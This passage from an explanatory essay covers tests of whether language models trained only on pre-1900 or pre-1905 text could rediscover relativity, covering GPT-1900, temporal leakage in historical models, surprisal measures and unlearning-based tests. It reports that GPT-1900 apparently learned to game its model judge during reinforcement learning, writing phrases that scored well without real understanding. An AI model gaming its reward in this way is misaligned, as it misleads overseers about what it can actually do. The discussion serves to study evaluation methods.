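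Level 6 protects best against recall, but the examiner has to check what had been published. E = mc², which Einstein derived from his theory later in 1905, is the obvious candidate, though Giacomini notes that Poincaré had already linked the energy of light to an effective mass in 1900. A safer choice is the prediction that a clock taken on a round trip returns behind an identical clock that stayed put.

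To test for level 4, the examiner could ask follow-up questions, as in the oral exam that Turing described. For example, the examiner could ask which of two clocks moving past each other is really slow. A machine that still assumes there is a true time will answer that the slow clock is the one moving through the ether, even if nobody can tell which clock is moving. A machine that has given up true time will answer that each clock is slow as measured by an observer moving with the other, and that there is no further fact about which one is really slow.

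## A model trained on text from before 1900

In 2026 the developer Michael Hla gave the evidence for relativity and quantum mechanics to a small language model he had trained from scratch on old text. He called the project *Machina Mirabilis* and the model GPT-1900. Shalyt and colleagues describe it as a recent attempt at the test Hassabis proposed, although in India Hassabis suggested a cutoff of 1911, and Hla chose 1900. Hla publishes his models on Hugging Face under the name mhla. Each has a model card, a short description of how he made it, and some of the cards show that the name "GPT-1900" is only roughly accurate.

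### The training text

GPT-1900 was trained on about 22 billion tokens, or some 16 billion words, from American newspapers and digitized library books, including the British Library's. The newspaper scans contain many errors, such as "num- Der" for "number". Hla cleaned up what he could and removed documents whose words looked too different from ordinary text.

He also had to remove modern documents that libraries had misdated. His filter rejected any document with an unmistakably modern word, such as "photon" or "transistor". It also rejected documents that mentioned years after 1900 five or more times, or that used at least three ambiguous words together, such as "quantum", "nuclear" and "radiation". That last rule may have removed some genuine pre-1900 physics, since writers in the 1890s wrote a great deal about radiation.

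The finished model has 3.29 billion parameters. Hla reports about 11 training tokens per parameter, but 22 billion tokens divided by 3.29 billion parameters is 6.7. He may have left out the embeddings, which are tables that hold a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. That would explain the difference. According to the cards, the model has 34 layers, each 2,176 numbers wide. In a standard design, these layers have about 12 × 34 × 2,176² parameters, or 1.93 billion. The output layer adds 0.07 billion, for a total of 2 billion, or 11 tokens per parameter.

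GPT-1900 had little text for its size. A common rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of computing. Hla also trained a smaller model on two passes through the text. *GPT-1900 (D26, 22B tokens)*, by mhla, lists its size as 1.68 billion parameters, so it had about 13 tokens per parameter on each pass.

### How capable the model is

On a general benchmark, GPT-1900 scored 0.14, while a comparable model trained on modern text scored 0.26. Part of this gap comes from the benchmark's modern language. Luo and colleagues tested GPT-1900 on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a description of an everyday activity. It got 32.3% right, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with half as many parameters, got 48.8%. They then selected questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern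 model rewrite them in the style and setting of an earlier century. GPT-1900's score rose to 36.0% and GPT-2 XL's fell to 41.2%, which narrowed the gap from 16.5 points to 5.2.

Still, GPT-1900 was a weak model. On multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, it got 36.7% of the easier ones right. On the harder ones it got 23.9%, which is no better than guessing. (GPT-2 XL got only 28.2% of the harder ones right.) Luo and colleagues also asked it about 498 events from before 1900, and it gave the correct year and some correct detail for 5.6%, or about 28. Its grasp of nineteenth-century physics is probably poor too.

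### From the base model to the physics test

Hla trained the base model further on physics texts, again to predict the next token. This should have helped make up for the shortage of physics in newspapers and general books. However, according to mhla's *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, these texts run up to 1905. They could therefore include Planck's 1900 proposal that energy comes in units, so the model might be recalling a good answer about the light from hot bodies from its training texts.

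Next, Hla taught the model to answer questions, using about 53,000 pairs of instructions and answers that a modern language model had written. For the models that went on to the physics training, he used a smaller set of 32,489 pairs, from which he had removed strong opinions and any moral judgments that didn't suit the period. The presence of such judgments suggests that the answers reflected some of the modern model's outlook, and a filter for opinions would not catch a modern way of explaining physics. Luo and colleagues, who restricted TypewriterLM's answers to the vocabulary of old documents, criticize this use of freely written modern answers.

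The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some of a model's answers to make similar ones more likely. Hla presented the model with physics contradictions, meaning observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. A model judge scored its answers. mhla, in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, names the method as REINFORCE, one of the simplest kinds. In outline, the program changes the parameters in proportion to

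(score − average score) × the direction that makes this answer more probable.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to one question and seven get a score of 0.2. The eighth happens to mention that energy comes in separate portions, and gets 0.8. The average is 0.275, so the program makes every token in the eighth answer more likely and every token in the others slightly less likely. The judge doesn't have to give a reason for its scores. After hundreds of such steps, the model may mention separate portions of energy whenever it answers a similar question, without learning why physicists would.

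Modern knowledge could therefore reach the model at every stage.

| Stage | What the model received | How later knowledge could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Base training | Books and newspapers | Misdated documents, and later additions to old books |
| Extra physics training | Physics texts up to 1905 | Work published from 1900 to 1904 |
| Instruction training | Answers by a modern model | Modern ideas, emphasis and ways of explaining |
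| Reinforcement learning | Scores from a model judge | Higher scores for answers that agree with modern physics |
| The test itself | Prompts by someone who knows the answers | The choice of observations and assumptions |

Reinforcement learning is probably the most serious of these for a test of discovery. Each score carries little information, as Turing pointed out about rewards, but the judge gives many scores, and all of them push the model towards modern physics. If the training questions covered the same topics as the test, the model was in effect coached for it. Even training on different contradictions could teach it a habit, such as answering that something thought to be continuous comes in lumps. That habit would help it on several questions about early quantum physics.

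### What the prompts gave away

In the test prompts, Hla gave the model observations and the classical assumptions that conflicted with them, then asked which assumption was wrong. A prompt of this kind about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, might state that dim violet light can do this while bright red light can't. It might then list the assumptions that energy is conserved, that light spreads its energy evenly along a wave, and that electrons carry electric charge.

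The prompt gives away a lot by stating that one of its assumptions is false, which physicists in 1900 didn't know. They could equally have blamed the experiment or added a new hypothesis, as FitzGerald and Lorentz did when they proposed that moving bodies shrink. The prompt also states the false assumption itself, so the model can produce something close to Einstein's answer by adding "not" to that statement.

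The model can also pick the right assumption by luck. If a prompt has four assumptions and the model picks one at random, it will be right a quarter of the time. In ten attempts, it has a 94% chance of being right at least once, so a reader who searches the answers for signs of insight will probably find some.

For special relativity, Hla used four prompts:

- chasing a beam of light
- approaching the speed of light
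- a train struck by lightning
- the Michelson–Morley experiment

Physicists in 1900 were discussing Michelson and Morley's result as a puzzle. But Einstein used the train and the lightning in a popular book of 1917, twelve years after he had solved the problem, to lead readers to the idea that simultaneity is relative. He described chasing a beam of light as a puzzle from his youth, but he wrote about it only in the 1940s. A model that receives these scenes doesn't have to work out that it should consider distant events and moving clocks, which was a large part of Einstein's achievement.

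Hla's prompt about gravity has the same problem. It asks about gravity and acceleration using an elevator, a version of Einstein's closed box. Zahavy considers imagining the box to be the leap that language models can't make, but here the examiner has already imagined it and leaves the model to draw the conclusion.

Shalyt and colleagues recommend a stricter version, in which the examiner gives the model only observations from before relativity and consistency requirements. The examiner could then include the Michelson–Morley result but not the train thought experiment.

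### What the model answered

Hla reported that the model showed glimpses of the right idea about the photoelectric effect, that light delivers its energy in definite amounts, and about the elevator, that nobody inside can tell gravity from acceleration. It showed such glimpses only occasionally on black-body radiation, the light from hot bodies that Planck had studied. Hla did not list special relativity among the successes, although four of the prompts were about it.

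The difference may arise because a model can get credit on the photoelectric effect for denying that light is continuous. Special relativity requires more, since a model that rejects the ordinary addition of speeds still needs a new account of time. It may also be easier for a model to write something that merely sounds right about lumps of energy than about how clocks behave.

Hla doesn't claim that his model understood even the topics on which it did best. He thinks it mostly produced plausible words and had probably learned to game the judge, which in reinforcement learning means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. A model can do this without intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge gives partial credit for "energy in definite portions", the model will learn to write that phrase, even if the reasoning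 around it remains nonsense.

Hla also found that adding irrelevant assumptions to a prompt could derail the model, which is strong evidence against real understanding. Someone who sees why dim violet light is a problem for the wave theory won't blame the charge of the electron just because a list includes it, but a model that depends on the wording may well do so. The finding also suggests that the model's successes depended heavily on prompts that had already narrowed down which assumptions to question.

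The way Hla chose his models adds to the doubt. He published v6 from step 385 of its reinforcement learning because its physics score peaked there, at 0.58, and he describes a later version, v11, as the best. *Machina Mirabilis* was exploratory, so it made sense to try many versions. mhla's *GPT-1900 Drafts* lists 15 other models from February and March 2026 whose names refer to reinforcement learning. But when someone picks the best of many versions by the same kind of score that the models may have learned to game, the winner's score will tend to be too high.

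A simple control would help separate insight from habit. The examiner could give the model observations that classical physics fully explains, with the same list of assumptions and the same request to find the false one. A model that understands the problem should answer that the observations contradict none of the assumptions, while one that habitually rejects continuous waves will reject them again.

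### Later text in the training data

Hla found that at least one mention of Einstein had got through the filter, in a translator's foreword. Old scientific works often reach English readers in later translations, which a catalogue may list under the date of the original. The main text is from the right period, but the foreword can explain how later physicists overturned it. A short foreword can do this without using "photon" or mentioning five recent years, so it could get past a filter like Hla's.

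Hla also acknowledges in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", but the card doesn't give the amount. The versions with the best physics scores, v6 and v11, both descend from that model, so they had learned from some later text before reinforcement learning began.

Library catalogue dates are one likely source of text from after 1900. Luo and colleagues found that Institutional Books, a large collection of scanned books from Harvard's library, may date a volume of a journal or other series by the year the series began. GPT-1900 was also trained partly on this collection, so its training text could include the 1920 volumes of a journal that started in 1880. This error is especially serious for a physics test because journals report new discoveries.

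Luo and colleagues found little sign of leakage when they asked GPT-1900 about 1,246 events from after its cutoff. It never gave both the correct year and correct details, and it gave some correct detail for only 0.2% of the events. This result isn't reassuring, because the model recalled events from before 1900 only 5.6% of the time. If its training text described 20 of the later events and it recalled each with the same probability, it would have about a 32% chance of recalling none of them. The questions also concern famous historical events, so a model could fail them all even if its training text included a page about Einstein.

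To deal with the problem, Hla built a second line of models with stricter filtering. He started with a base model trained only on text from before 1900, trained it for five passes over pre-1900 physics texts, and then applied instruction training and reinforcement learning. The instruction answers still came from a modern model, so this removes one source of later knowledge but leaves others. Still, if the strict and standard models gave equally good answers to the same prompts, the later text in the standard base model probably wasn't responsible for the glimpses.

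### GPT-1905

Hla also trained GPT-1905, which is a better candidate for a test of special relativity. It has the same design and number of parameters as GPT-1900, but learned from about 40 billion tokens, nearly twice as many. That is about 12 tokens per parameter, or 20 excluding embeddings. Hla trained it on 64 Nvidia H100 processors, far less hardware than a leading AI company uses.

The model was trained on books and newspapers published before 1905. Hla writes in *GPT-1905* that it has learned about Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of electrons but "has never heard of special relativity or the photon". The quoted claim describes what Hla intended, and the same problems with catalogue dates and later editions could affect this model too.

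The choice of sources also affects what the model could have learned. Lorentz published his 1904 transformation in the proceedings of a scientific academy, which a collection of books and newspapers may not contain, and the English version of Poincaré's St Louis lecture came out shortly after the cutoff. GPT-1905 may therefore have a harder task than its cutoff suggests, because it has less of the mathematics to copy and fewer hints about clocks.

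Nobody appears to have published a test of GPT-1905 on relativity. Hla has released it as a base model, and his draft models don't include a version of it trained to reason. An examiner could still learn something without post-training by applying Evans's measure of surprise to an English translation of Einstein's 1905 paper. A modern translator's style would affect the result, but the test would not need instruction answers or a model judge.

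### What a failure at this size can show

GPT-1900's failure on special relativity is almost no evidence about whether language models can form new concepts. We would expect a model that guesses on harder school science questions to fail whether or not Zahavy is right that language models are structurally incapable of the jump to new concepts. Shalyt and colleagues think we would learn something profound from a failure under controlled conditions, but the conditions here were too loose and the model too weak.

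An examiner could first test whether the model understands physics that was already in print, for example by asking it why FitzGerald thought that bodies shrink as they move through the ether. If it can't explain this, its failure to discover relativity probably reflects how poorly it learned the old theory. The failure is good evidence about its ability to make discoveries only if it can explain the puzzles of 1900.

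The experiment is more informative about methods of testing. The model gave answers that sounded like Einstein but very probably didn't understand them. If a much larger model gives answers of the same quality to the same prompts, examiners shouldn't count them as discoveries either. They would need to see the model still answer correctly when the prompt contains irrelevant assumptions, and derive something that the prompt didn't mention.

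A larger historical model might do that. Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters, got 55.8% on the easier school science questions, about 19 points more than GPT-1900. But its training text extends to 1930, well after special relativity was published in 1905, so it can't be used to test whether a model could rediscover the theory. The supply of text from before 1905 is fixed, though builders can scan more of what survives, add French and German, and train on the same pages several times. If a model trained on all of that still failed, too little training text might be part of the reason.

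## Keeping later knowledge out of a historical model

If a larger historical model derived relativity, examiners would first have to make sure that its training data had not described the theory. Temporal leakage, the presence of information from after a historical model's cutoff, has affected even carefully built models. The best-documented cases are talkie-1930 and TypewriterLM. Their cutoffs are too late for a test on special relativity, but anyone building a model with a 1904 cutoff would face the same problems.

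### Why builders start from scratch

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can make a modern model fully ignore what it learned about the years after 1904. They compare the model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget that a world war followed. They therefore trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with four billion parameters each, only on text from before chosen cutoffs, although this costs much more than prompting.

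Economists call the problem lookahead bias. Suppose a bank tests whether a model can forecast inflation from US Federal Reserve statements. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) points out that a modern model reading a 2021 statement may already know that inflation rose in 2022. Its forecasts for past years would then be more accurate than its forecasts for next year.

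One solution is a series of models with yearly cutoffs, so that a researcher can always use one whose training data ends before the document being studied. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes such a series, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. To check for leakage, the researchers gave each model a list of recent US presidents and asked it to name the next one. The models got 67 of 83 answers right for elections before their cutoffs, and none of 73 for later elections. The model with a 2021 cutoff, for example, named Joe Biden as the winner in 2024. This is good evidence against large leaks, because the models usually answered correctly for elections before their cutoffs. But so much text mentions presidents that a model could pass this test even if its training data included several pages, written after its cutoff, about a less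 famous subject.

Models with much earlier cutoffs have to learn from scanned documents. Levine and colleagues trained talkie-1930 on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on web text. The twin scored higher on knowledge questions, but its lead shrank by about half when they removed questions that would make no sense in 1930. The two models did about equally well on basic language and number tasks.

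Levine and colleagues tested whether historical models could learn something new by asking them to write Python, since nobody in 1930 had written about programming languages. They showed the models a few example programs and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. The historical models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, and every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. For instance, talkie was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is a very small step compared with rediscovering relativity, but talkie almost certainly didn't memorize the answer.

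### Wrong dates

Builders usually rely on library catalogues to decide which documents are old enough. Catalogues sometimes date a whole series by its first year, and this error let later volumes into TypewriterLM's training data. It may also have affected GPT-1900.

When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM when Czecho-Slovakia was founded, it answered 1918, which is five years after the model's cutoff. They traced the answer to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely source was a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that started in 1789.

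Physics journals can be hard to filter by date. The *Philosophical Magazine*, a British journal, first appeared in 1798 and had published work on relativity by 1909. If a catalogue dated all its volumes to 1798, the 1909 volume would pass a filter for a 1904 cutoff. A search for modern vocabulary would probably miss it too, because physicists' vocabulary changed little in five years. The model's builders could leave out all journals, but the model would lose most of the physics it needs. It would be better to date each volume from its title page and leave out any that they can't date.

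Searching the text for later years helps, but it also produces false alarms. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Szymon Kocur describes checking almost 300,000 Polish documents from 1800 to 1918. In one encyclopaedia, scanning software had misread 1289 as 1989. Other documents did mention later years, including a loan from 1908 that would run until 1968 and a comic story from 1905 set in 1953. Kocur also found 13 scans from a collection that lends modern editions, none of which could be identified from the catalogue's dates.

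### Later additions to old books

A document with the right date can still contain later text. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our* gives the example of a 1925 book with a preface from a 1960 edition. Editors also add footnotes, and the translator's foreword that exposed GPT-1900 to Einstein was also a later addition.

To catch such text, Levine and colleagues built an anachronism filter that detects short runs of words that don't belong before 1931. It classifies whole documents, so a long book with one modern footnote may still pass. An early version of talkie, with seven billion parameters, could give information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, because the filter had missed some later text. The final version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

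Translations are harder to catch because the whole text is later than its catalogue date suggests. One of Kocur's sources classified books by the period of the original work, so his training data included 11 volumes of Marcel Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. Text that certainly dates from after 1918 made up 0.04% of the corpus from this source, and he puts the upper limit at 0.38%. Someone building a relativity test in English might want to add a translation of Lorentz's 1895 German book, but a translator who knew relativity could easily use a modern term where Lorentz had a vaguer one.

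Scanned library pages also carry stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' names. Luo and colleagues removed as many of these as they could, along with web addresses. They mention TimeCapsuleLLM, a model of London English from 1800 to 1875, which sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". This shows that the model has learned from text added long after its cutoff, although the phrase reveals no physics.

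### Scanning software and tokens

Scanning software can add modern words that are not on the page. Older programs tend to replace an unclear word with one that is common today. *Post-OCR-Correction*, which describes a collection of corrected scans, gives "internet" as an example. Newer programs, which use AI models that can read both pictures and text, make fewer mistakes overall, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts. *BHL OCR Leaderboard*, which tests current models on 2,165 pages from old natural history books, reports that some models make up text when a page is nearly empty.

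Lorentz's 1904 paper uses notation that looks wrong to a modern reader, and a scanning model that has learned the finished theory might "correct" a smudged equation to the textbook version. The training data would then contain the modern equation in a document correctly dated 1904, which could seriously damage a relativity test.

Even a model's list of tokens can contain later knowledge. A program builds this list by finding sequences of letters that often occur together in a large sample of text. If the sample is modern, a word such as "spacetime" may get its own token, but if the sample is old, the word would be split into several tokens. For *SciTBERT*, a set of models of scientific papers and patents with yearly cutoffs, Gebhart and Funk (2026) built a separate token list for each year. Luo and colleagues also made their token list from historical text. Gebhart and Funk taught their models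 which documents were related by using only citations that existed at the cutoff. Later citations would have shown which papers turned out to be important.

### Help from modern models

After a historical model has learned from old text, it still has to learn to answer questions. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on sample answers taken from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and other books with a regular layout. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's answers, and trained talkie to write more like the highly rated ones. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

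The talkie developers accept that the modern judge made the model's behaviour less true to its period. After this stage, the seven-billion-parameter version wrote in "listicles", the numbered lists common on websites. The developers hope to use historical models as judges in future.

Luo and colleagues were stricter about TypewriterLM's sample answers. Every word in an answer had to occur in the old passage it came from, or in a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". Any number had to occur in the passage. Suppose the passage is "The ether fills all space and carries the waves of light." The checking program would accept "The ether carries the waves of light" but reject "The ether is an outdated theory", because "outdated" and "theory" are in neither the passage nor the list.

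They made a first set of 1,000 answers this way. Claude Opus wrote a question for each one, and people checked the questions for later knowledge. They then trained a version of TypewriterLM to write questions, which produced 287,860 more pairs. The rule keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers, but modern models still wrote the first questions and helped choose which pairs to keep.

The strict rule may have made TypewriterLM less helpful. A modern judge preferred its answers to GPT-1900's in at most 46.5% of comparisons, although TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters. However, GPT-1900 was trained on answers that a modern model wrote freely, and the judge may favor that style.

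Builders of financial models often take existing sample answers and remove the modern ones. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) used a modern model to keep only "timeless" examples, which mention no real events, people or dates. This filter is sensible for predicting share prices, but it wouldn't work for physics. It would keep an exercise about a moving clock even if the answer used special relativity, because the exercise mentions no real events, people or dates.

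### Measuring surprise

One way to look for leakage in a finished model is to measure how much later events surprise it. Levine and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both use bits per byte, which is the model's total prediction error divided by the length of the text:

bits per byte = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/(B × ln 2).

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to each token in turn, and B is the number of bytes. In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark takes one byte. Dividing by ln 2 converts the error to bits. Different models split the same text into different tokens, so comparing their average error per token wouldn't be fair.

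Suppose a model with a 1913 cutoff is tested on the sentence "The Berlin Wall falls." It might give the five tokens probabilities of 1/8, 1/1,024, 1/4,096, 1/512 and 1/4, which are errors of 3, 10, 12, 9 and 2 bits. The total is 36 bits for 22 bytes, or 1.64 bits per byte. A modern model would give "Wall" a higher probability after "Berlin". If its errors were 3, 8, 1, 3 and 1 bits, the total would be 16 bits, or 0.73 bits per byte.

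Levine and colleagues tried this with nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Talkie's surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dating from 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM's surprisal averaged 1.23 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.62 for later ones. A modern model's surprisal stayed fairly flat over the same period.

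The historical models' surprise started to rise shortly before their cutoffs, probably because people keep writing about an event for decades. A model with a 1913 cutoff is therefore trained on much more text about 1860 than about 1910. A model with a 1904 cutoff would likewise probably be weak on the physics of 1903, which it would need most to rediscover special relativity.

These averages show that most later text stayed out, but a few leaked pages would hardly change them. They also reflect changes in subject and style as well as the effect of the cutoff. Kocur partly avoided this by putting period words and later words into matching sentences. His largest model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte for the later words, a gap that modern Polish models did not show.

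Examiners could make a similar test for relativity by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to "a moving clock runs slow" and "a moving clock runs fast". A modern model should assign the first a much higher probability. If a 1904 model did too, its builders would have good reason to search its training data for the source.

### Recalling later events

Luo and colleagues also asked questions about the events, because surprise doesn't show whether a model can use what it has learned. They removed events whose descriptions revealed the year, and then any that Google's model Gemini couldn't identify and date, which left 1,744 of the 2,344. They asked each historical model to explain what the event was and when it happened, and Gemini marked the answers. The strict standard required the right year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question. The lenient standard required only the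 detail.

The table gives the results, with lenient scores in brackets. All the models had learned to answer questions except TimeCapsuleLLM, which only continues text. Mr. Chatterbox is a small model of Victorian English.

| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte, before and after cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 1.32, 1.87 | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
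| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.23, 1.62 | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.54, 2.19 | 5.6% (13.5%) | 0.0% (0.2%) |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.67, 2.25 | 0.2% (1.2%) | 0.0% (0.1%) |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65, 1.96 | 0.0% (0.5%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

As with GPT-1900, a low figure in the last column is weak evidence against leakage if the model recalls few earlier events. TimeCapsuleLLM has a perfect score for leakage but recalled no earlier events under the strict standard. TypewriterLM's 0.1% is a single event out of 1,168, the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919. The model recalled about one in 16 earlier events. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, that single event suggests that its training data described about 16 of the later events. This estimate is very rough and may be too low, because the training data probably contains less about a leaked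 event than about one from the model's own period.

Luo and colleagues' test can miss a model's knowledge of later events, as talkie's result shows. Talkie recalled no later events under the strict standard, even though Levine and colleagues had found that it could give information about Roosevelt's presidency. In an answer they published, talkie names him as president from 1933 and lists three of his laws, but gives 1935 as the date of two that Congress first passed in 1933. The test can also detect a leak in one run and miss it in another. In an earlier run, talkie gave the correct year for the start of the New Deal, Roosevelt's economic programme.

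Questioning a model directly can be just as misleading. The Decoder reports that talkie described a second world war as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Yet its training data included some details of the Second World War. If a 1904 model answers that it does not recognize relativity, this is weak evidence that its training data contained nothing about the theory.

Questions reveal even less of what a base model has learned. Before post-training, talkie recalled only 2.9% of earlier events and TypewriterLM 0.9%, though both had learned more than they could express in their answers. Leaked knowledge may be hidden in the same way.

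### What a clean model can guess

A model can also appear to have later knowledge when it has none. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models the date of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the US economy had grown by more than 2% a year. The score is the chance that a model leans more towards "strong" for a quarter with strong growth than for one with weak growth, so random guessing should give 0.5.

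Some models that couldn't have seen most of the answers in training scored as high as 0.64. Their answers probably followed patterns, such as varying by decade, that happened to match the economy. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compared modern models with a series of models, using for each quarter one whose training had ended before that quarter. Six of the seven modern models outscored this series, which is much stronger evidence of memory than a score above 0.5.

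A relativity test could use the same kind of control. Examiners could give the prompts to a model with an 1870 cutoff, which predates the Michelson–Morley experiment and local time. If its answers scored as well as the 1904 model's, the idea would probably be coming from the prompts or the judge.

If the builders publish their training data, examiners can also search it directly. Arunkumar and colleagues searched OLMo-2's data and found that its Federal Reserve documents stopped in November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. Searching the training data of a model with a 1904 cutoff for "Einstein" would be quick and catch many leaks, but it would miss an article that described moving clocks running slow without naming him.

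### The supply and quality of old text

Stricter filtering leaves less text to learn from. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and Hess, 2025) describes a collection of 242 billion tokens from Harvard's library. Luo and colleagues took almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training data from it, but could use only about 53 billion tokens after selecting for date and scan quality. To make up for the shortage, they trained the model on the text about 2.6 times over. Repeating text helps less than adding new text. In Kocur's experiments, using a larger model improved the results about twice as much as a second pass through the data.

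Less text is available in languages other than English. Kocur collected everything he could find in the Internet Archive's Polish holdings from 1800 to 1918, which came to about 3.1 billion words, enough for a model with 349 million parameters. German and French libraries must have much more, but adding their text would require people who know those languages well enough to check it, so Levine and colleagues mostly kept to English.

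Much of the surviving text is also badly scanned. In talkie's training data, a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* refers to the "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary scans reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computing. Simple rules for removing errors raised this to about 70%. Better scanning software could help further, but the best available programs insert modern facts, so Levine and colleagues are building their own for old documents.

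Cleaning the training text can remove physics along with errors. Luo and colleagues discarded passages with a high proportion of symbols or capital letters and, in their main collection, paragraphs under 100 characters. Both rules would tend to remove equations. Kocur's cleaning dropped about a tenth of the lines in his scans, but those lines contained 52% of the digits. A model could therefore be trained on a great deal of text about Maxwell's theory but few of his equations. Scientific papers were also scarce in TypewriterLM's training data, where the collection of Royal Society papers made up only 0.13% of the total.

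In April 2026 Levine and colleagues said they were training a model comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they thought would be enough to train a model that matched the original ChatGPT. As of early December they do not appear to have released either model. The team's list of models on Hugging Face, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, contains only the base model, the version that follows instructions and the modern twin, all with 13 billion parameters. The trillion tokens would include text up to 1930, so builders of a 1904 model would have less.

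## Rediscovery tests for models that already know the answer

A model with a 1904 cutoff will probably be weak at physics because it has so little text to learn from. Modern models are far more capable, but their training data includes relativity. An examiner can still test them by disguising the discovery so that the model doesn't recognise it, erasing the model's knowledge of it, or inventing a world whose laws nobody has written about.

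### Disguised discoveries

An appendix to *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a small test of disguise. The researchers gave a language model with 20 billion parameters five pairs of rival explanations and asked which one in each pair was the reinterpretation, meaning the one that keeps the same predictions but needs less structure. One pair was relativity and Lorentz's ether theory. Two came from later disputes about the expansion of the universe and the structure of crystals, and the researchers constructed the other two as controls.

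Each pair of explanations appeared in three forms. The first used the real names. The second replaced every name with a meaningless label but kept the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. The third used meaningless labels and left out the statistics. The model answered each question 12 times, with the two explanations in random order, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

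| Pair | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers concluded that, in these cases, the model seemed to recall the answer rather than judge the explanations. Relativity was the exception because its algebra made it identifiable. The factor 1/√(1 − v²), which is γ with the speed of light set to 1, is just as recognisable if someone renames v as q.

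Recall can't be the whole explanation, because the constructed pairs had no history to remember and their score fell the most. Names also help with reasoning, since it is easier to reason about a quantity when you know it is a mass than when you know it only as "q7". The overall score was 48%, but without relativity the model was right in only 17 of 48 trials with the names hidden, which is worse than guessing and suggests that something in the questions misled it. However, the test asked one fairly small model just a few questions, 12 times each, and the model only had to choose between two theories that people had already written down.

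To disguise relativity better, an examiner would have to hide the formula as well as the names. The examiner could replace the equations with tables of numbers, but would then have to choose which quantities to tabulate, as BACON's programmers did.

### Recent research problems

AInstein states the problem a discovery solved but withholds the solution. In the current version, Mishra and colleagues use 1,214 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference rather than landmark discoveries. One model turns each paper's abstract into a problem statement that leaves out the solution. Another proposes a solution, then revises it using its own criticism and that of a different model. A model judge then decides whether the proposal would solve the problem and whether it matches the published method.

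The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on more than 70% of the problems but matched the published solution on at most 19%. On one problem, two models independently proposed storing hierarchical memories in a curved space, as the paper had done. On another, the paper had sped up AI agents using a technique from computer processors, which start on a likely next step before it is clear whether that step will be needed. The models suggested more routine improvements, such as saving earlier results.

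The gap between success and matching is weaker evidence of genuine problem solving than Mishra and colleagues suggest. A proposal that doesn't match may be a good alternative, a standard method the model remembers from other papers, or an idea that wouldn't work. Nobody built or tested the proposals. The success rate also depends heavily on the judge. When Mishra and colleagues changed judges, the success rate of another model, Qwen-235B, rose from about 44% to 67%, while its match rate stayed at about 8%.

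Twenty human AI researchers compared some of the proposals with published solutions to newer problems, without knowing which was which. They thought the model's proposal solved the problem better in 73.5% of the comparisons where they had a preference. But they often disagreed with one another, and they too judged the ideas without trying them out.

In a relativity test, an answer that doesn't match Einstein's could be nonsense, or it could be Lorentz's theory.

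### Erasing a discovery

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes making a modern model forget a result and then asking it to derive that result. Developers already use methods for making models forget, called unlearning, to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material. Yang's test has five steps.

1. The examiner chooses a result, such as a theorem.
2. The examiner lists everything that would give it away, including paraphrases, equivalent results, and intermediate results from which it follows. Yang calls this list the forget-closure.
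3. The examiner trains the model to forget everything on the list.
4. The examiner checks for leftovers by rewording questions, examining the model's internal values, and seeing whether a little extra training brings the knowledge back.
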